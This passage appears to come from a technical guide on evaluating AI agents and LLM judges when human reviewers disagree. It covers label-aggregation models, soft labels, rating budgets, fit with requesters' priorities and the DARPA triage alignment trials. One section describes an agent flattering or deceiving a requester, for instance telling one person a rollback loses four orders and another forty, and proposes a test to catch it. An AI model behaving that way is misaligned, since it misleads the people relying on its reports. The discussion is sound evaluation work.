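| Waiting (item 9) | 50% | 49% | 72% | 96% |
| Redirecting traffic (item 10) | 75% | 96% | 98% | Over 99% |

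The algorithm corrects B's mistake on item 10. It also turns three evenly split items into near certainties, all in favour of customer operations. Its final estimates show no errors by C or D. They show A accepting 83% of good recommendations and 50% of bad ones, and B accepting 67% of good ones and 50% of bad ones. An evaluator who saw only those figures might retrain the engineers or drop them from the panel.

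This happens because C and D agree on all ten items, while A and B differ on item 10. The shop can compare the two explanations by assuming each is true in turn and calculating the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the ratings together with the assumed correct levels. Values closer to zero mean a better fit. The log-likelihood is about −18.8 with C and D's ratings as the truth and about −21.2 with A's, which makes the data about 11 times less probable under A's. A single misreading by B is therefore enough to make the model treat the engineers' priorities as errors on three other items.

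Correcting B's rating brings the scores closer, to −17.7 and −18.3, and the members of each camp now agree perfectly with each other. The scores still differ because C and D accepted six recommendations and rejected four, while A and B accepted seven and rejected three, and the formula slightly favours the more even split regardless of whether speed matters more than customers' orders.

If the shop trusted this result, it would score the current agent at 60% and the rival at 70%, and buy the rival. But if it fitted the model to both agents' recommendations together, with B's mistake corrected, the two camps would fit equally well. The ratings would then give no reason to prefer either agent.

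STABLEVAL's partial credit doesn't solve the problem, because the probabilities end up so close to 0 or 1 that hardly any uncertainty remains. Its smoothing would keep them away from 0 and 1, but how far away depends on how much smoothing the evaluator chooses. Even a probability of 50% would be misleading, because it would suggest that the rollback is either good or bad and nobody knows which. The reviewers know what the rollback would do, but they disagree about whether it is worth it.

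The model also treats reviewers' errors as independent once the correct level is fixed, so it counts agreement between C and D as two separate pieces of evidence. But they agree on items 7 to 9 because they share a priority, and adding ten more customer-operations leads would make the evidence look stronger without adding any. Bonagiri and colleagues list shared biases and social influence among the cases their method may not handle, and warn that such models could hide "genuine minority perspectives".

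*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a related model, *GLAD*, that estimates each item's difficulty as well as each reviewer's ability. It might classify items 7 to 9 as difficult, which would penalize the engineers less, but it still assumes that a more able reviewer would find the right answer.

The Dawid–Skene model can still be used for questions that have a right answer. Pullin and colleagues describe its goal as estimating each item's true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". *BayesPath* (2026) uses a version of it for an AI system that identifies tissue on microscope slides. The system classifies each slide several times, and the model estimates the system's typical errors, such as classifying heart as muscle, without anyone labelling the slides. The shop could use the model for questions such as which data centre would receive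 the traffic or what caused an outage.

### Comparing distributions of ratings

An evaluator can also compare each agent with the full distribution of reviewers' ratings on an item, called a soft label, without looking for a correct level. Item 7's soft label is 50% accept and 50% reject, and item 4's is 100% accept.

The agent needs a distribution too. The shop could run it many times on the same incident and count how often it recommends the rollback. Cross-entropy then measures how badly the agent's distribution q predicts the reviewers' distribution p:

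cross-entropy = −(sum over options of p × log₂ q)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, m:

JSD = ½ × sum of p × log₂(p / m) + ½ × sum of q × log₂(q / m)

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common. On item 7, the two measures give:

| How often the agent recommends the rollback | Cross-entropy | JSD |
|---|---|---|
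| In half its runs | 1.00 | 0 |
| In 90% of its runs | 1.74 | 0.15 |
| In every run | Infinite | 0.31 |

JSD avoids two problems with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is infinite if an agent never chooses an option that a reviewer chose. Its lowest possible value also depends on how much the panel disagrees, since no agent can score below 1 on an evenly split item, so cross-entropy scores aren't comparable between test sets with different amounts of disagreement.

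Both measures give their best score to an agent that in effect tosses a coin on item 7. Matching the spread of opinion is a strange goal for an agent that has to act, though it is sensible for a system that has to predict what people will think. Customers would lose their orders on some nights but not others, for no reason anyone could give. Soft labels also preserve mistakes. On the uncorrected item 10, an agent that always redirects the traffic has a JSD of 0.14, while one that leaves it in the failing data centre a quarter of the time scores a perfect 0.

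A better use for soft labels is to test whether an agent can predict how controversial its advice will be. The shop could have each agent estimate what share of reviewers would accept its recommendation, and score the estimate. An agent that recommends the rollback and predicts a split panel would score higher than one that recommends it and predicts unanimous approval. The score would not measure whether the rollback was a good idea.

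### A separate score for each camp

The table at the start of this comparison gives the most useful description of the two agents. The current agent scores ten points higher than its rival with the engineers and ten points lower with customer operations. A director can use these figures to choose an agent by deciding which group to prioritize.

If one agent scored higher with both camps, the choice would be easy. If the shop divides its reviewers into more camps, one agent will less often score higher with all of them, and each camp will have fewer reviewers.

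Separate scores are also less precise than they look. The ten-point difference among the engineers comes from three items, two of which favour the current agent and one the rival. Its rough 95% confidence interval runs from −25 to +45 points. The shop would need more than 110 items with a similar mix for the interval to exclude zero.

### More items or more reviewers

Suppose the shop can collect at most 1,000 ratings. It could collect one rating on each of 1,000 recommendations or 20 ratings on each of 50. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice by simulation. In the paper, N is the number of items and K is the number of ratings per item.

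The researchers used five sets of human ratings, on toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive text and tweets about jobs, to set realistic levels of disagreement. For each simulated item, they drew a set of probabilities for the possible answers. The simulated people and model A answered according to those probabilities, while model B answered according to the same probabilities with some random noise added. Model A was better by design, so the researchers could check how reliably a test detected the difference. They varied the total budget from 100 to 50,000 ratings and K from 1 to 500.

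One measure, accuracy, is how often a model's most common answer matches the people's. Another, total variation, adds up the differences between the model's and the people's share for each answer. The table shows the smallest budget at which the difference was significant under each measure at the usual 5% level, when noise made up 30% of model B's probabilities. It also shows the value of K that gave the clearest result at that budget.

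| Source of the ratings | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: K | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 options | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 options | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

When models are compared on accuracy, adding items usually helps more than adding reviewers per item, because each item counts only as a match or a miss. Additional reviewers make the majority on an item more certain, but they can also hide the difference between the models. Noise changes how often model B gives each answer, but its most common answer is often still the right one, so with many responses per item it scores about as well as model A. In one set of simulations with 2,500 ratings, model A beat model B 86% of the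 time with one response on each of 2,500 items, but only 41% of the time with 100 responses on each of 25.

Comparing an agent with the distribution of opinion works better with more reviewers, because a few ratings give only a rough estimate of that distribution. If half of all engineers would accept a rollback, the share who accept it in a random sample of four has a standard error of 25 percentage points. The standard error falls to 10 points with 25 engineers and 5 points with 100.

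Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that evaluators often need more than ten raters per item, not the usual one to five, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found something similar for numerical scores in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* When they measured the average distance between a model's mean score and the human raters' mean score, even a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item. Counting the items on which one model beat another worked better with more items and fewer raters.

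The figure of ten applies when evaluators want to measure the range of opinion. In the simulations, one or two ratings per item were generally enough to check whether an agent matched the majority. A shop that wants to know which agent follows an agreed refund policy should therefore test more refunds, while a shop that wants to know how much people disagree about each agent's advice should recruit more reviewers.

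The most extreme results may not hold for real agents. A budget of 1,000 ratings at 120 per item covers only about eight items, and a budget of 250 at 240 per item covers one. So few items are enough in the simulation because model B is noisy in the same way on every kind of item. A real agent might handle memory faults well and payment faults badly, and a test with eight incidents could easily miss that.

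Pandita and colleagues also used as many responses from each model per item as there were human ratings. Some of the benefit of a higher K may therefore come from running the models more often, which is usually much cheaper than hiring reviewers. The best K also depended on the statistical method. When the researchers looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the clearest significance test, total variation did best with one to ten ratings per item.

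Neither simulation records who gave which rating. The shop could satisfy a rule about ten reviewers by asking ten engineers from the same team, and not hear any objection to losing customers' orders. It should make sure that each camp has several reviewers before deciding how many more it needs.

Homan and colleagues recommend a multistage bootstrap for testing the difference between two agents. Each round resamples the items, then the ratings within each item, so the result reflects uncertainty about both items and ratings. In their simulations, this method detected real differences with less data than tests that first averaged the ratings. If the same few people rate everything, as in the shop, the evaluator should resample reviewers, keeping each reviewer's ratings together, because reviewer A's ratings on items 7 and 8 reflect the same priority.

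### Why divided items barely separate agents

Adding items helps less if most of them divide the panel, which Elangovan and colleagues explain with a calculation. If 60% of experts choose the majority label on an item, a new expert of the same kind will match that label 60% of the time and a coin toss 50%, a gap of 10 points. On items where 90% of experts agree, the gap is 40 points. An evaluator would need roughly 190 of the divided items to put the gap outside the usual margin of error, but fewer than ten of the items with 90% agreement.

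The chest X-ray results follow this pattern. When the five radiologists who set the labels agreed on whether an X-ray showed a medical device, such as a tube, three other radiologists matched their label 98% of the time and Google's Gemini 3 matched it 72% of the time. When the five split three to two, the other radiologists matched the label 67% of the time and Gemini 62%. The gap between the radiologists and the model shrank from 26 points to 5, although the model was no better at reading X-rays. The five split this way on only 50 X-rays, so the exact size of the smaller gap is uncertain.

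Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, especially when overall scores are below 80%, and giving the most weight to items on which experts agree. The shop's two agents tie on those items, because they give the same advice on all seven that the panel agrees about after B's correction. The agents differ only in whose priorities they follow, and adding the divided items to the same total would make that look like a difference in skill.

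### Agents that change their advice

The comparison so far has used one recommendation from each agent per incident. But language models generate text partly at random, so the same agent may recommend a rollback in one run and advise against it in another, given the same evidence.

*Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) tested six AI systems on four hospital cases that doctors handle differently. In one case, the systems had to decide whether to restart a blood thinner before sending home a patient who had just recovered from a bleeding ulcer but had a high risk of stroke. Each system answered each case five times, in a new conversation each time. Going by their most frequent answers, three systems would restart the drug and three would not. Four of the six varied their answer across the five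 runs, including two that departed from their most frequent answer twice.

OpenEvidence, a system built for medicine, was the only one that never changed its recommendation between runs of the same case, across all four cases. That consistency doesn't make its advice better, and Landon and colleagues point out that its confident tone can mask uncertainty. The study used models from spring 2025 and very short case descriptions, so it provides little evidence of how often current agents change their recommendations. Five runs can also miss inconsistency, since an agent that departs from its usual advice 10% of the time has a 59% chance of giving that usual advice in all five.

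Evaluators still need to check whether a model's answers are consistent after turning down its randomness. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* used the lowest randomness setting and ran each model three times on each of 60 dilemmas to measure how stable the answers were.

Suppose the shop's current agent usually gives the advice in the incident example, but gives the opposite advice in 40% of runs on items 7 to 9. The standard deviation of its score with the engineers across runs of the test would then be about 8.5 points, nearly as large as the ten-point gap between the agents, so a single run could make either agent look better. Averaging five runs would reduce the standard deviation to about 3.8 points.

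To avoid collecting five times as many ratings for five runs, the shop can group the runs that recommend the same action, have reviewers rate each distinct action once, and weight each rating by how often the agent recommended that action. Five runs on one outage can't replace runs on five different outages, because they only show how consistent the agent is on that one. A multistage bootstrap should therefore keep each run grouped with its incident.

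The shop should also report how often each agent changes its advice between runs on the same item, because an average can hide this. An agent that recommends the rollback on item 7 in half its runs scores 50% with both the engineers and customer operations, which looks like a compromise. On any given night, though, one department gets what it wanted and the other gets nothing, and neither can plan for the result.

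## Measuring fit with what the user wanted

The shop's reviewers have rated every recommendation by their own priorities, but an agent works for the person who asked for help. Suppose engineer A is on call during item 7 and types, "The checkout is broken, please sort it out." The agent recommends an immediate rollback, which will lose 40 orders and restore the checkout ten minutes sooner. That fits A's priorities, because A would accept losing up to 500 orders to save those ten minutes. If customer-operations lead C types the same sentence, the rollback doesn't fit, because C would accept losing no more than five.

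More expertise wouldn't settle the matter, because outside specialists might all agree that ten minutes of sales are worth more than 40 orders, and C would still not have what C wanted. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in software, where an application's functions can pass their tests but the application can lack the controls a person needs to use those functions.

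A recommendation can also fit what the user wanted and still be unsound. On item 5, for example, an engineer who wrongly blames the database for the outage may be delighted when the agent recommends restarting the database. An evaluator should therefore score soundness and fit separately.

### Ways to learn what the requester wanted

The shop can ask requesters for their priorities before the agent answers, so that the agent can't influence their replies. But people can't foresee every case. C might say "never lose an order" without having thought of a fault that charges customers twice. Asking about specific trade-offs, such as how many orders C would give up to save ten minutes, is more useful than asking for a list of priorities.

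Requesters can also rate the recommendation afterwards, which brings out needs they hadn't thought to mention. But by then the agent may have persuaded them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. A click on "approve" during a live outage is even weaker evidence, because the requester may not have read the recommendation.

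Using past choices takes none of the requester's time, but the choices are ambiguous. C may have refused last month's rollback to protect customers' orders or to keep a security fix in the new release. Park and colleagues point out that an action can come from any of several values, each of which can also lead to other actions.

Finally, a third party can read the request and guess what the user wanted. This is often the only option for old requests, but the guess may reflect the third party's own priorities.

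The shop would probably do best to record the requester's limits beforehand, collect a rating afterwards, and investigate any conflict between the two. If C approves a rollback that loses 40 orders, either the limit of five lost orders was wrong or the agent talked C into approving it.

### How well third parties guess

*Trace2Eval* relies on third parties throughout its evaluation. Shi and colleagues took 129 real requests to coding agents, many of them vague, and rebuilt the files each user had been working with. Two annotators independently scored each agent's output on 11 criteria, and a third read their reasons and set the final score. Experts weighted the groups of criteria at 50% for accuracy, 35% for code quality and 15% for user experience.

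Agreement among the annotators, and between them and a judge, can show that people apply the criteria consistently, but neither comparison involves the user who made the request. A user who wanted a quick prototype to show a client might have put user experience first and hardly cared about code quality.

Shi and colleagues also gave the agents feedback based on the criteria and let them revise their work, which raised scores by about ten points on average. Since the feedback and the new scores used the same criteria, the gain doesn't show that the original users would have been happier with the revised work.

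Guessing what someone wants from their background works poorly. In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to answer opinion polls as people of a given region, education or income would. Describing the group raised average accuracy by 0.2 to 6.8 percentage points. For people earning at least $100,000, it lowered the largest model's accuracy from 70% to 56%. This fits the finding in *Beyond Demographics* that a person's earlier ratings are much more informative than their age or education.

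Direct comparisons between third parties' ratings and requesters' own are scarce, but the shop could easily run one. It should report the results separately for items on which people differ, because a good overall score can hide errors on those items. Suppose C tries to guess A's ratings but gives C's own view. C will be right on the seven of ten items that everyone agrees about once B's mistake is corrected, and wrong on all three where A's priorities matter.

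### Crediting a question or a stated assumption

A user who writes "Please sort it out" hasn't told the agent how many orders it may lose. A test that accepts only a final action will penalise an agent for asking the user, even when asking is sensible.

*ProactBench* offers a useful way to score whether an answer meets needs the user didn't state. Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) built 198 conversations in which a simulated user mentions details that imply such a need. In one, the user asks what belongs in a design review package and mentions that the coordinator is away this week. A language model wrote the scoring criteria before the tested model answered, and the tested model never saw them. An answer scored 1 if it warned that the coordinator's absence put the schedule at risk, 0.5 if it only noted the unfinished coordination work, and 0 if it ignored the problem.

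Writing the criteria first prevents an evaluator from inventing a hidden need to suit whatever the agent said. The criteria are still a third party's guess, because there was no real user to consult. Harfi and colleagues don't count clarifying questions as proactive, so the shop needs its own rule for those.

One approach is to compare what each response is worth to the requester. Suppose the agent gains 1 point for the action the requester wants and loses 1 for the opposite. A question costs 0.2 because of the delay. If the agent states its assumption, such as "I assume that losing 40 orders is acceptable", the requester notices and corrects a wrong one 80% of the time, also at a cost of 0.2. With probability p that the agent's guess is right, the expected scores are:

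silent guess = p − (1 − p)

stated assumption = p + (1 − p) × (0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 1)

question = 1 − 0.2

| Chance that the guess is right | Silent guess | Stated assumption | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

With these numbers, asking the question is best when the agent is less than about 64% sure, and stating the assumption is best above that. The shop would have to choose its own numbers. If the agent acts without waiting for approval, nobody can correct its assumption in time, so stating it adds nothing.

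An agent shouldn't get credit for asking how many orders are open if it can look that up, or for asking about things that wouldn't change its advice. The shop can test whether a question affects the advice by replaying the incident once with A's limit as the answer and once with C's. If the agent recommends the rollback both times, asking wasted the requester's time.

### Setting an agent to one person's priorities

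DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has tried to measure fit with a particular person directly. Its call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), describes a programme to develop software that can make decisions without a person supervising each one. An example is battlefield triage, in which a medic chooses whom to treat first. The programme compares the software's decisions with those of a particular person or group, rather than with a correct answer.

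DARPA calls each dilemma a probe. The answers reveal attributes, which are tendencies such as avoiding risk or sticking to rules. An alignment score, notionally from 0 to 1, measures how closely a program's attributes match a person's. Different organisations developed the measurements, built the software and ran the evaluation, so the builders didn't evaluate their own work (DARPA, 2023).

The medical triage alignment dataset was an early test of whether language models can follow such attributes at all. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, present 62 scenarios covering six attributes:

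| Attribute | What a high value means | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follows the rules even when they waste time | 3 |
| Fairness | Treats people alike whatever their group or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefers a predictable outcome to a better average one | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stays with current patients | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favours patients with more moral merit | 12 |
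| Utilitarianism | Tries to do the most good for the group | 21 |

Researchers wrote scenarios and labelled each choice as high or low on an attribute. They then told a model to act with a high or low value of that attribute and counted how often it picked the matching choice. A model that ignores the instruction scores 50% overall, because it gives the same answer under both settings and that answer matches only one of them.

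Telling the models what to value worked fairly well. The best model, Llama 2 13B, improved its accuracy from about 50% to 80% on high settings and 76% on low ones. Its accuracy reached 83% and 86%, respectively, when the researchers also ran it several times with the opposite instruction and counted those answers as votes against. Another model, Falcon 7B, hardly improved. When Ravichandran and colleagues repeated the test with four newer models, simple instructions raised accuracy from about 50% to between 66% and 75%. These figures show that a model can often make choices that match a described trait, but no real medic's choices were involved.

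A real person has several priorities at once. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe a target as a list of numbers from 0 to 1, one for each attribute. A language model scores every option on the same attributes, and a formula picks the option closest to the target:

distance = √(sum over attributes of (option's score − target)²)

Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes the same method in the software the company built for In the Moment. A requester can inspect the scores to see why the agent chose an option. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025) brings the idea of matching choices to an individual into a civilian setting, using people's tolerance for risk.

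Applied to item 7, with invented scores for speed and for orders kept, the formula gives:

| Option | Speed | Orders kept | Distance from A's target (0.9, 0.3) | Distance from C's target (0.5, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back at once | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Let customers finish first | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Save open orders, then roll back | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

An agent set to A's target rolls back at once, and one set to C's target waits, as A and C would want. But the last option is nearly as fast as an immediate rollback and loses nothing, so both would surely prefer it, and the formula picks it for neither. Measuring distance from the target penalises an option for being better than the target as much as for being worse. That makes sense for an attribute such as risk aversion, where a person may want neither more nor less. For speed and saved orders, the shop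 should weight each benefit instead of setting a target level.

### How the alignment score works

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, explain how one of the In the Moment teams calculated the score:

1. A person answers a series of triage dilemmas, and each answer gets a value on the attribute, such as how strongly it favours saving the most lives.
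2. A method called kernel density estimation turns those values into a smooth curve. It places a small hump at each value and adds the humps together, so the curve is highest where the person's choices cluster.
3. The program answers dilemmas too, and its answers produce a second curve.
4. The score comes from the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two curves. The lower the divergence, the better the alignment.

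The team first tried using a single number for each person, but scores bunched between 0.3 and 0.5, even for programs designed to match perfectly. Using curves instead spread the scores out.

Comparing curves discards which answer went with which dilemma. Suppose a medic and the program each choose to save the most lives in nine of 12 dilemmas. Their curves can be identical even if they make opposite choices in six of the 12. If the shop used this score, it should also report how often the agent made the same choice as the requester.

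The curves also need a lot of data. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 dilemmas per scenario, but they used about 12 per attribute in one study and six in the next.

### What the trials found

The early results were mixed. In a study of 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust. They revised the dilemmas and ran another study, in which alignment predicted trust for one attribute, saving the most lives, but not for the other, patients' later quality of life. After they changed how they scored people's choices, alignment predicted trust for both. The new scoring may well be better, but the researchers developed it after the old one had failed, so it would be fairer to test it on new participants.

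The main results come from McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They recruited 75 people from the US Army and the Virginia Air National Guard, most of them combat medics, and analysed up to 64. They measured four attributes:

- how much a patient's responsibility for the situation should count
- how much belonging to the medic's own unit should count
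- how far medics put their own safety first
- whether to search for more casualties or stay with current ones

Each participant then saw decisions by an AI set to a profile close to their own, one set to a distant profile, and a baseline AI with no profile. They rated how much they trusted each. Alignment correlated with trust at 0.22 when the AI matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several. When participants had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, they picked the aligned one 85% of the time.

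A correlation of 0.23 means that alignment accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. That is compatible with the 85% because some people are more trusting than others, which weakens a correlation across people but has less effect when one person compares two options. Noisy profiles may also have weakened the correlation.

The 85% also comes from a forced choice, so it shows which AI people preferred, but not whether they would have let an AI decide if they could have made the decision themselves.

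British researchers ran similar trials in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, participants made decisions first at a desk and then in virtual reality. They reviewed decisions by a "medic" whose priorities either matched or clashed with their own. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI, so their attitudes to AI couldn't affect their answers. Dstl's account doesn't report results.

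The US programme's second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cyber defence, where people must weigh confidentiality, integrity and availability. The shop faces a similar trade-off, since an immediate rollback on item 7 makes the checkout available sooner but loses data. Kitware says the phase aims to raise the preference for aligned systems over baselines from 60% to 85%. But in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), the company describes the same figures as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI, which is a much stronger claim.

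### Trust is not correctness

DARPA defines trust as willingness to delegate. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, presents the alignment score as a way to establish "appropriate trust". But people can be willing to delegate to a system that makes bad decisions. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) separates a choice, such as which path to take at a fork, from the choice of how to decide, such as whose advice to follow. The trials measure the choice of whose advice to follow.

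In a related pilot study, *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) gave triage scenarios to 263 civilians with no medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 87% greater when the AI made the same choice as the participant, though participants had little basis for knowing whether either choice was medically sound. Explanations had their largest effect when participants already agreed with the AI, so they seemed to reinforce trust more than create it.

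Alignment is more defensible as a measure when every option is acceptable. The shop could have experts remove the unsound options, then use the requester's priorities to choose among the rest. On item 5, restarting a healthy database should stay excluded under every profile.

### Whether a profile carries over

A profile is useful only if it predicts choices in situations that weren't part of the measurement. McVay and colleagues tested this in virtual reality, where participants could move around freely. The attributes they had measured with structured dilemmas predicted whom participants treated first, whom they evacuated and how they reacted to threats. This is encouraging, but the new situations also involved triage, so the result doesn't show whether a profile predicts other kinds of decisions.

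Cohn and colleagues argue that attributes stay stable even when behaviour changes. A medic who wants to save the most lives might begin with patients who are likely to survive and later turn to more critical ones, without any change in values. This is plausible, but an evaluator could use it to explain away any failed prediction, so the evaluator should write down what the profile predicts before the person chooses.

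For A, the shop could assume that the limit of 500 orders in ten minutes scales with time, which gives 50 orders a minute. It would then predict that A accepts a rollback that saves two minutes and loses 80 orders, but rejects one that saves two minutes and loses 150. If A rejects both, the limit doesn't scale that way. Even a good prediction about orders may not apply to a fault that exposes customers' addresses.

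The form of the profile matters too. *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that many systems assume people add up weighted benefits, whereas interviews showed that many people apply rules with thresholds. For example, C may count each lost order against an option, up to five, and refuse any option that loses more. A weighted sum would miss that limit and accept any number of lost orders in exchange for enough speed.

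### Copying a bias and flattering the requester

An agent that matches a person's choices also matches their prejudices and bad habits. Ravichandran and colleagues give an example in which a car injures a thief and, less seriously, a person who tried to stop the theft. The model treated the thief first by default, but when set to a high value for moral desert, it treated the other person first because of their greater "moral merit". The second choice matches the target perfectly, but many doctors would consider it bad medical practice.

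People don't necessarily want such a faithful copy. Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 people about AI for self-driving cars and for allocating donated kidneys. More than a quarter considered it essential that the AI decide as they would "with sufficient time and information". Over half rated correcting systematic errors or biases as essential or very desirable. A profile measured from hurried choices may therefore include errors and biases that the person would like the agent to leave out. The shop can reduce this risk by showing A what the profile implies, such as a willingness to lose 500 orders for ten minutes, and letting A revise it.

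Flattery is harder to detect because it raises the requester's ratings. Park and colleagues cite research showing that language models agree with users even when the users are wrong, and that this agreement affects how people rate the advice. An agent tuned to please C could learn to recommend what C wants, which is fit, or to deceive C by saying that a rollback will lose hardly any orders.

The shop can separate the two by keeping the incident the same and changing only the requester. The agent can change its recommendation to suit the requester, as long as it reports the same facts. If it tells A that the rollback will lose 40 orders and tells C that it will lose four, it should fail, even if C is satisfied. The shop can run the same test with a requester who confidently blames the healthy database, in which case a good agent will explain why the evidence points to a different cause.

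### The right decision for the wrong reasons

A requester can agree with a recommendation and reject the reasoning behind it. Park and colleagues studied this with 121 people, who first completed a questionnaire about their values. The researchers used the answers to work out which option each person's values favoured in eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three AI advisors then replied. For someone who puts family first, they might answer:

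| Advisor | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares decision and reasons | Keep the family time | Being present is how you care for your children | 31% |
| Shares only the decision | Keep the family time | Saying no leaves you free for a bigger offer later | 29% |
| Shares only the reasons | Take the promotion | The extra money will help you care for them | 40% |

The last column shows how often participants chose each kind of advisor as the one they would ask. They most often chose the advisor that used their own values to argue for the opposite decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may seek advice to consider alternatives, not only to hear their own view confirmed.

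Another possible explanation is that the researchers misjudged which decision some participants favoured, because they inferred it from the questionnaire instead of using participants' own answers to the dilemma. Some people who value family most may have wanted the promotion. If so, the advisor labelled as disagreeing with them actually agreed. Asking participants for their own decision first would distinguish between the explanations.

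The preference for shared reasons alone weakened when participants considered giving the same advisors new tasks, and no advisor was then clearly the favourite. Participants declined every advisor 12% of the time when it would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The drafting tasks involved different situations, but the consulting and acting tasks were the same, so the rise from 12% to 38% is a fair comparison. A forced choice, such as the one in the military study, can hide how often people would reject every option.

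The agent's reasons matter to the shop because they help predict what the agent will do next time. A may welcome a rollback that the agent justifies by saying customers can't pay. If the agent's reason is that a shorter outage will look better in the monthly report, A should worry about what it will recommend when looking good in the report conflicts with customers' interests. Requesters should therefore rate the recommendation and the reasons separately, although an agent's stated reasons may not be what produced its advice.

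### Item 7 with two requesters

The shop can now score several possible responses to "please sort it out", using the limits that A and C gave in the interviews:

| The agent's response | Facts correct | Fits A | Fits C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back now, which will lose 40 orders and save ten minutes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Let customers finish first, which will take ten minutes longer | Yes | No | Yes |
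| Ask how many orders it may lose to save ten minutes, then follow the answer | Yes | Yes, after a delay | Yes, after a delay |
| Roll back now, which will lose no orders | No | Yes | No |

If the shop knew only how satisfied A and C were when they read each response, the last response might well rank highest, because it promises both of them what they want. C would learn about the 40 lost orders only when customers began to complain.

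## Using language models as judges when people disagree

The shop's agent makes recommendations every day, and the shop's four reviewers are too busy to rate them all. The shop would like a language model to rate most of them, but first it has to check the model's ratings against the reviewers' ratings. This is difficult because the reviewers disagree with each other, so they can't supply a single correct rating for each recommendation.

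Evaluators usually check a judge by comparing how often it agrees with each reviewer to how often the reviewers agree with one another, though this comparison favours the judge. In the incident example, pairs of reviewers agree on 75% of items on average, so a judge that agrees with individual reviewers that often looks like a reasonable fifth member of the panel.

### The agreement ceiling

Suppose a judge gives the majority's rating whenever there is one. It agrees with all four reviewers on items 1 to 6 and with three of the four on item 10. On items 7 to 9, where the reviewers split evenly, it agrees with two of the four whichever rating it gives. Its average agreement with a single reviewer is (6 × 1 + 0.75 + 3 × 0.5) / 10, or 82.5%. No judge that gives one rating per item can do better.

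The ceiling is usually above the human figure, even on a very large panel. If a share m of reviewers give the more popular rating on an item, a judge that gives it too will agree with a randomly chosen reviewer with probability m. Two randomly chosen reviewers will agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². The judge's advantage is:

m − m² − (1 − m)² = (1 − m) × (2m − 1)

The judge agrees with a randomly chosen reviewer at least as often as two reviewers agree with each other, because m, the share of reviewers who hold the majority view, is at least one half. The gap is largest when m is three-quarters, where the judge agrees with a reviewer 75% of the time and two reviewers agree with each other 62.5% of the time. The judge scores higher because it always gives the majority answer, while some reviewers give the minority one.

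Small panels add to the advantage. When four reviewers split two against two, only two of the six pairs agree, but any judge matches half the panel. A judge can therefore beat the shop's reviewers while knowing nothing about the difficult items:

| Judge | Agreement with all four reviewers | With the engineers | With customer operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies engineer A | 82.5% | 95% | 70% |
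| Copies customer-operations lead C | 82.5% | 65% | 100% |
| Right on items 1 to 6, tosses a coin on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Even the coin-tossing judge scores above the reviewers' 75%. The other two judges both reach the ceiling, although they give opposite ratings on items 7 to 9. The shop can tell these two apart only by reporting agreement with each camp separately. It could also ask the judge to predict how each camp would rate a recommendation, instead of asking for one verdict when the panel is divided.

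The same pattern appears in real data. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated seven political-science studies with JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. In one study, survey respondents compared pairs of explanations of how interest rates change and chose the more knowledgeable one. These respondents' own explanations had scored well. On the 140 pairs judged more than once, two judgements of the same pair agreed 75.2% of the time, so no model could have agreed with more than 87.1% of the judgements. JEV agreed with 80.1%.

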